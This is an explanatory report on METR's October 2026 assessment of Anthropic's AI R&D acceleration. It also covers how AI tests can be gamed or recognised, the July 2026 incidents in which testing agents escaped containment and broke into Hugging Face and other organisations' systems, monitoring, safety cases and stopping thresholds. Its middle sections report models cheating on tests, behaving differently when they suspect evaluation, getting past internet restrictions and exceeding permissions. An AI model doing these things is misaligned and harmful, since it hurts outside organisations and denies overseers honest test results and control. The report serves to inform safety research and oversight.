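METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the material Anthropic provided included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, estimates of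 algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's staff could not freely use the unreleased models or Anthropic's systems.

METR measured the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's progress since October 2025 on the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The acceleration factor of 1.9 is the ratio of the new pace to the old one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user dprkay (2026) gives the recent trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year, so the earlier trend was about 15.

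The 95 per cent confidence interval for the factor runs from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its analytical choices, it got values from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

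This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi concedes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace.

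A jump could have an ordinary cause, such as a larger model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of models, larger than the Opus models before it. A company can make one unusually large model without changing its long-run growth in computing power, and progress may then slow down again. dprkay thinks METR's assessment rules out a jump without a steeper trend afterward. But the data also fit a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the one before Mythos.

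These readings of the past year lead to very different forecasts. The table shows how many points Anthropic would gain in the next year under each reading, with the earlier trend at about 15 points a year.

| What happened after October 2025 | Gain in the next year |
|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | 15 points |
| One jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 25 points |
| A new steady pace, 1.9 times the old one | 29 points |
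| A pace that will rise 1.9-fold again | 55 points |

In the last row, the acceleration compounds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. One year of faster growth isn't enough to tell whether the acceleration compounds. It could still happen, because METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, METR's staff changed their minds about this several times as they learned more, and they aren't confident in their conclusion.

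### Is the index a fair measure?

The AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. As Salvaggio warned, gains on these tasks may not carry over to other research work. METR lists this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

The index may also understate how fast models are improving. Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which can't measure improvement beyond full marks. METR adds that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world capabilities.

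When METR included models from every developer, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the gap. The figures for Anthropic's earlier period may be too low, which would mean that 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make their scores a better guide to real ability than the rivals' scores.

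An acceleration factor can also be high because the earlier period was slow. METR gives this as another reason for caution, since Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more normal pace for the company was 20 points a year, 29 points a year would be an acceleration factor of only 1.45, and there would be less of a speed-up to attribute to AI.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

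METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute growing at its old rate would add about the same number of points each year, so it could explain the additional points only if it had grown faster. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that every 1 per cent of extra training compute adds about 0.065 index points. If that roughly holds for Anthropic's index too, the additional 14 points would have required about eight times as much training compute as the old trend would have supplied by the end of the year. METR's staff had the company's training-compute records and would almost certainly have noticed such a large increase.

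METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that's right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's pace, which is now 1.9 times the old one, and without AI the company would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It also reports that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic mostly used AI as an assistant, though they told METR about "signs of life" in more independent work.

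One possible cause is easy to confuse with training compute. A company also needs chips for its experiments, most of which never lead to a released model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that these chips deserve much of the credit. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

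Labour includes work by both people and AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more research compute. Suppose AI doubles effective labour, and the company doubles its research compute to keep up. Software progress also doubles, with labour contributing 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute 45 per cent. If this split applies to the 80 per cent that METR attributes to AI, the share due to AI labour is 44 per cent. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half, and says that the result doesn't depend on this particular formula.

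Whether to count research compute separately depends on the purpose of the estimate. If Anthropic bought the additional chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. But a government that wants to slow development needs to know which inputs it could restrict, and Tadepalli thinks his result favours limits on research compute. His argument relies heavily on what Anthropic had an incentive to do.

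Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

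Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Its staff disagreed about parts of the evidence, and much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for this work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also discloses that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

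It isn't clear which way such pressures would push the estimate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might attract investors, but it might also attract regulators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate in August had been just below two, while its public report said "not yet by a factor of 2". METR and Anthropic therefore reached similar numbers, though they used much of the same data.

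### Twelve times for the staff, twice for the company

Anthropic staff who used the company's best model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. Why, then, was the company improving its models only about twice as fast?

Part of the answer is that the number 12 is unreliable. METR considered the informal polls behind it very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

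Staff may also have different ideas of what "12 times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict interpretation of an earlier claim that AI had made staff four times as productive. Under it, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely. By the same standard, a twelvefold gain would mean each employee doing a year's work every month. Staff answering a quick poll may instead be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, or counting work that would not have been worth doing without AI.

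But even if the answers were accurate for the tasks people had in mind, the company would speed up much less. Suppose a researcher has 40 hours of work. AI speeds up 32 of those hours (80 per cent) by 12 times and doesn't help with the other eight, which are spent on meetings, decisions and waiting for results. The 32 hours shrink to 2 hours 40 minutes, so the whole job takes 10 hours 40 minutes and the researcher works 3.75 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the researcher would work only five times as fast. If AI sped up only half of the work by 12 times, the researcher would work 1.85 times as fast.

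Limited computing power reduces the effect further. In Greenblatt's formula, 3.75 times as much labour with the same research compute makes software progress 3.75^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Models also improve because companies train larger ones, not only because software gets better. If half of the earlier progress came from larger training runs, and these keep growing at the same rate as before, total progress becomes only about 1.5 times as fast.

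| Stage | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI helps with | 12 |
| The researcher's whole job | 3.75 |
| Software progress, with research compute on its old trend | 2.1 |
| All progress, if larger training runs supplied half of it | 1.5 |

With these invented shares, a true twelvefold gain on most tasks would produce an acceleration at the bottom of METR's interval. Reaching 1.9 would also require about twice the research compute of the old trend, or help from other causes. Reports of a twelvefold gain are therefore compatible with a measured acceleration of about two. The measurement doesn't confirm those reports, however, because a smaller gain spread over more of the work could produce the same result.

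### Other measures of research automation

Companies and outside researchers have tried to measure AI's contribution in other ways, mostly by recording the amount or quality of its work.

The simplest way to measure the speedup is to count code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. AI can write a long program with almost no effort from the engineer, but the extra length doesn't necessarily make the program better.

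Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so their mistakes about what counts as leading could affect the result. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed of research, AI would have to speed up much of the other work too, which agrees with what METR heard about AI mostly assisting people.

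Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The index's figures for February (1 per cent) and August (26 per cent) can't support a precise date on their own. A straight line through them reaches 51 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent about a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same figures, which is often how a new technology spreads, reaches 92 per cent by February 2027. Progress could also slow if the remaining work is harder to automate.

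In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The milestone doesn't measure how much time the system saves. If a task would have taken a researcher two days, and the researcher now spends half a day on instructions, corrections and checks, the speedup on that task is at most fourfold, however fast the system works.

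Controlled trials measure time directly, but they are getting harder to run. METR's first trial used data from February to June 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second trial's results were unreliable. Developers increasingly refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Suppose half of all developers work twice as fast with AI and won't give it up, while the other half gain 10 per cent. A trial that only the second half joins would find a gain of only 10 per cent.

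METR had cut the pay for the second trial from $150 to $50 an hour, which also affected who took part. When a developer supervises several AI agents at once, it is also unclear how much time to assign to each task. Better trials could fix some of these problems, but they would still measure how fast individuals finish software tasks. To show how much AI speeds up a company, researchers would also need to know which tasks limit the company's pace.

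Researchers can also check whether public results are appearing faster. In an August 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Researchers can use such records without a company's cooperation, but companies keep many of their best training methods secret. The number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking and where.

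Because each measure misses something, some researchers want to track several together. A July note by Cunningham surveys ways to compare AI agents while accounting for their running costs and how well people perform. In October, METR proposed a list of questions about how much AI speeds up AI research. It thinks the public needs the answers to judge the risk of losing control of AI.

The data that METR saw at Anthropic show how a set of measures could work together. Headcount, research compute and spending on agents measure what goes into research, estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure what comes out, and test scores measure the finished models. If spending on agents rises tenfold and algorithmic efficiency improves no faster than before, the agents are probably not helping much with the research that matters. If efficiency improves faster while agent use stays the same, something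 other than AI is probably responsible. Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress, which connect the research inputs to the test scores.

### Evidence from other companies

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, but OpenAI and Google have published data on how their staff use AI at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares these data with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. Naam finds that models inside the two companies complete much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks and popular forecasts suggest. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

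This supports the worry that test scores overstate ability in less tidy work. But people probably give harder tasks to better models. If they do, the success rate on those tasks could stay flat while the models improve, and a horizon calculated from them would understate the models' progress. Naam's comparison also can't show whether Anthropic has sped up, because Anthropic hasn't released equally detailed data on its own use. A model that still fails at long tasks could save researchers a lot of time on short ones.

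Benchmarks are becoming less useful for determining how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks". This can't replace an independent analysis, but if it included even rough figures for algorithmic progress and research compute, outsiders could check METR's analysis more easily and test the 80 per cent estimate against Tadepalli's explanation.

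## Can the tests be trusted, and can they be run without harm?

Much of the evidence about how fast AI is improving comes from testing models. A test stops being informative when a model can do nearly everything in it, and it can mislead when a model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. Testing also did harm in 2026, when models broke into outside organisations' computers.

### Where a test runs out

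To measure a time horizon, METR times human experts on most of the tasks in a suite, runs a model on every task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50 per cent. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

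A simplified example shows why. Suppose all 31 long tasks take people exactly eight hours, and a model's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. If the model solves 25 of the 31, its odds are 25 to 6, and its horizon is 8 × 25/6, or about 33 hours. If it solves 28, its horizon is about 75 hours. Three extra successes more than double the horizon, and both estimates are extrapolations far beyond the eight-hour tasks the model attempted.

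Cheating also makes test results harder to trust. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the test or used forbidden strategies. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
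|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for something other than the skill being tested. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

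METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but people test a new model partly to find out whether it departs from the trend, and they can't learn that from the trend itself.

Results below the ceiling are uncertain too. In March, METR estimated that correcting for errors in the task lengths could lower the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 per cent. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon in software might manage only one to three minutes of visual computer use.

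Longer tasks would raise the limit of what the tests can measure, but they are slow to prepare. To time a 160-hour task, METR would have to pay an expert, and preferably several, for about four working weeks, and by then the model might have a successor.

### When a model recognises the test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The scores depend partly on how the question is worded, because a wording that works well with one model can do little better than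 chance with another.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real conversations, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it misbehave in only 2 per cent of tests. A model that recognises a test may instead behave worse than usual because it thinks its actions have no real consequences, or it may deliberately do badly on a test of ability.

Some models say in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, saw Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in up to a third of its scheming runs. They also cite a rise in such remarks from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are lower limits on how often the models recognise a test, since a model can do so without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026)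 describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model voiced such suspicions too often.

But a model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test, and evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model's score for recognising tests therefore shows that its results could be wrong, but not by how much. Researchers can investigate further by changing a model's internal activity. In one experiment, this made a model trained to behave differently in tests behave as it did with real users. Outside evaluators would need access to the model's internals to do this.

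METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary tests before release can't distinguish a model that hides its misbehaviour from one that behaves well.

Tests also miss failures nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways once staff began using it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access. This trial and error worked because the company could withdraw the model.

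### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main intrusion began on 11 July. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, some of which ended up in a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

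Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and the company publicly accepted responsibility two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The company had a system for monitoring models' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

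The incident also exposed a problem with very hard tasks. They keep a test informative for longer, but they also give a persistent model more reason to look for a way around the rules. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI has since begun training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

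After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, with the earliest case in April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software ran on 15 real systems. The incidents involved only six runs, about one in 23,500, but a company that runs this many tests will see rare failures.

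Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm providing the tests, instructions to Anthropic's models wrongly said that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models mostly took real systems for part of the exercise, the opposite of the mistake that usually worries testers. One model inferred that the systems might be real but then rejected that conclusion. The newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

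Testers can make a test more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise it, but a model accustomed to realistic tests has more trouble telling when it has reached a real target.

### Did a test become a deployment?

In the 2012 minefield argument, a commenter warned that people who test a self-improving AI might deploy it without meaning to. Part of this happened in the 2026 incidents, when models under test acted on the outside world although nobody had decided to release them. OpenAI didn't find out until eight days after the main intrusion began, and Anthropic didn't find out until about three months after its earliest incident.

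None of these cases involved a system improving itself. The models were attempting security exercises, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wrote in September that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". The incidents therefore provide no evidence that capability can rise sharply during a test. However, OpenAI reports that its agents achieved more together than any one of them could have alone. A group can thus be more dangerous than testers would expect from its members' individual scores, even if no member improves.

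The damage was also limited enough for people to investigate and repair it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which fits Christiano's expectation that smaller failures will come before a catastrophic one. But OpenAI hadn't acted on the signs in May, and the organisations it harmed had never agreed to take part in the experiment.

### What the companies changed

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped work in its research systems that let its leading models execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later assessed this work case by case and let some of it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run while it studied smaller ones, and the largest run was still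 on hold on 26 August.

The new monitoring system checks models' activity as they work and adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run them. If staff receive an alert about a likely serious violation and can't rule out the violation within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), also reports a temporary halt in training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training new models by six weeks, but said this decision was independent of any security incidents.

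OpenAI had to pause again in September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. That month it also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its permissions. A bad result can justify a delay even if the model recognised the test, because a model that wants to be released has little reason to fake bad behaviour. It does have a reason to fake good behaviour, so a good result may not justify a release.

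### Safety cases for training

On 29 September OpenAI proposed that companies prepare a safety case before large reinforcement-learning runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to the development of AI systems, including their training.

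A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company". The company divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It might argue that the model is unlikely to escape, citing earlier models' attempts to break out of the same environment. It might also argue that monitors would catch an escape, citing the share of staged attacks they detected.

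Suppose the test environment fails to contain the model once in 100 runs and the monitors miss one escape in 20. If these failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one run out of 2,000. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be good at avoiding the monitors, so the risk could be much closer to one in 100. The safety case needs evidence for independence as well as for the two figures.

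Safety cases also change what happens when the evidence is unclear. They require a company to have a sound argument for safety before it starts, so if a test gives a time horizon that could be 11 or 270 hours, the company has to support its argument with other evidence. If it only had to stop when there was proof of danger, the same result would give it no reason to stop.

Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that companies should track how often models recognise tests and set levels that would block further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished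 models. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. It also said that leading models should train without live internet access, but that isolation alone isn't enough to contain them. These rules are stricter than the ones OpenAI had in July, but the managers who hold a veto under its September proposal work for OpenAI, which wants to train the model.

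### What can be measured without a dangerous system?

Some measurements can be made without running new experiments on a powerful model. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used models released since 2019 to estimate that time horizons had doubled about every seven months. Other measurements require testers to run the system they are worried about.

| Question | What has to run | Main weakness |
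|---|---|---|
| How fast has AI improved? | Models already in use | The trend may change |
| How much does AI speed up a company's research? | Nothing new, since staff and spending data are enough | Companies keep most of the data secret |
| Do better agents make better improvements? | Small self-improving systems | The result may not hold for large ones |
| Can the newest model attack real systems? | That model, in isolation | The isolation may fail |
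| Would a model that could take over do so? | That model, free to act | Nobody might survive to use the answer |

Isolation is hard to test safely. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, because a weak model's failure to break out would show little about whether a strong one could. Such tests need extra barriers in case the model gets out.

Estimating the recursive reproduction number doesn't require tests of this kind, because company records and trials of models already approved for staff would supply most of the data. Companies could therefore learn a good deal about whether their AI development is self-amplifying without letting a dangerous model run freely, but they wouldn't learn what the resulting models would do if they had a real chance to take over.

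## At what measured level should development stop?

The early-warning threshold, the measured level at which a company has agreed to act, has to lie below the level at which its AI becomes dangerous, or the company will stop too late. The company tests its models only at intervals, and capability keeps rising between tests, while the results are evaluated, and while managers decide what to do.

### How far below?

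Suppose capability doubles every d months, and the interval between tests, the evaluation and the decision take T months together. In the worst case, capability crosses the line just after a test and the company stops T months later. By then capability has doubled T/d times, so the line belongs at

1/2^(T/d)

of the dangerous level. With T = 6 and d = 4, capability doubles one and a half times before the company stops, and the line belongs at about 35 per cent of the dangerous level. If progress speeds up to a doubling every two months, the line drops to 12.5 per cent.

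| Time to react (T) | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 3 months | 59% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 1 month | 84% | 71% | 50% |

The line's position depends only on the ratio of T to d, so a company whose progress becomes twice as fast has to react twice as fast to keep its line in the same place. Suppose a company with a six-month procedure drew its line at 35 per cent of the dangerous level, then sped up from a doubling every four months to one every two. It would reach the dangerous level three months after crossing the line, halfway through the procedure, and nearly three times that level by the end.

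Six months isn't an especially pessimistic figure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, provides for a Risk Report every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company also assesses new models when it releases them, which shortens the wait between assessments, but much of the research happens with models it hasn't released.

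Possible errors in the tests are a reason to lower the line further. METR's standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval extending to 40 hours, about 3.5 times as high. To allow for an error that large, a company would have to divide its line by 3.5, lowering it from 35 per cent to 10 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that we know the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens when it can do tasks that take a person a month (about 160 working hours). With T = 6, the line would be at 57 hours if capability doubles every four months and at 20 hours if it doubles every two. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure either, because their limit is 16 hours. If the danger instead begins with week-long tasks, the lines would be at 14 hours and 5 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol's standard estimate is already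 above the lower one. No experiment has shown which of these assumptions is closer to the truth, or whether time horizons are the right scale.

### Lines drawn on the pace of research

A company can set its threshold on the pace of research instead of naming a dangerous level. A faster pace shortens d, which uses up any margin. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, quoted by Transformer, gave this reason when it warned that a model that improves itself might cause a burst of gains that "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". The passage explains why a company needs a threshold but doesn't say where to put one.

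Anthropic's policy sets a threshold it calls dramatic acceleration, defined as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", according to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the company's August risk report. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the threshold applies if the company either observes a doubling or expects one. The company can measure a doubling only after the pace of progress has risen. It can forecast one earlier, but outsiders can't easily check that forecast.

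*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough note from the non-profit research organisation Forethought, proposes a more detailed scheme. It sets the danger level at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If a company used to halve the computing power needed for training every 12 months, such an AI would let it do so every four months. In one year, better training methods alone would have the same effect as eight times as much computing power. The note compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without more chips, but from a much more capable starting point. According to the note, a threefold speed-up would probably require AI that can do more than three quarters of AI research tasks.

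The early-warning threshold in Forethought's scheme is a doubling of the rate of progress. Under this scheme, a company should pause, unless strong protections are already in place, if it makes three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. The long period makes a false alarm from a lucky run less likely. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough. The company should take these measurements every two months.

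An average over 18 months can lag well behind the present pace. If the pace starts doubling every year, the 18-month average reaches twice the old pace after about 20 months. By then the current pace is 3.2 times the old one, and it had already tripled about a month earlier. The six-month average gives about four months' notice before the pace triples, but the company might need six months to react.

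Forethought recognised that this sign would fail if progress accelerated suddenly, so it added a test that doesn't depend on a change in pace. The company would choose, for example, ten AI research tasks. If a model can't do five of them without help, it is presumably too weak to triple the pace. The test only has to be easy enough that any dangerous model would pass; it doesn't have to predict the size of the speed-up. A company can run it before putting a model to work, which makes it the best early warning in the scheme. Its drawback is false alarms. If a model passes but the company doubts that it would speed up research much, the company could pause, let a few employees use the model, and measure its effect in a randomised trial.

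In the theory of self-amplifying development, these lines correspond to values of R, the recursive reproduction number. By the formula 1/(1 − R), a pace that settles at twice the old one corresponds to R = 0.5, and three times corresponds to R = 0.67. Development becomes self-amplifying when R exceeds 1, so a company whose R rose slowly would pass both lines first. But a company with R just above 1 can take more than a year to speed up noticeably, so a measured pace below the lines doesn't rule out self-amplifying development.

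### How Anthropic approached its own line

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low catastrophic risk from automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined this argument using some non-public material.

METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim. The reviewers faulted the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. They also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could automate the whole job. This bears directly on when development should stop, because METR thought such a speedup could also contribute to a catastrophe.

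METR accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since the model's release, and would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. This is decent evidence that the model was safe, but it came too late to serve as a warning. If the model had been dangerous, people would have learned this from reports of the damage. So METR asked Anthropic for indicators that would change earlier.

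By August, Anthropic was closer to the line, a twofold research speed-up. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company still said publicly that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. Rodriguez reports that METR estimated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data. That estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement, but its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't show that the company was below the line.

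Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an external review of the August report, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't.

Whether Anthropic had crossed the line also depended on how the definition was read. METR compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. If that help had made them 10 per cent faster, METR's factor of 1.9 would be about 2.1 against a period without AI, which is over the line. But METR attributes only about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and counting only that part lowers the factor from 1.9 to about 1.7, which is under the line. The measurement error is larger than either correction.

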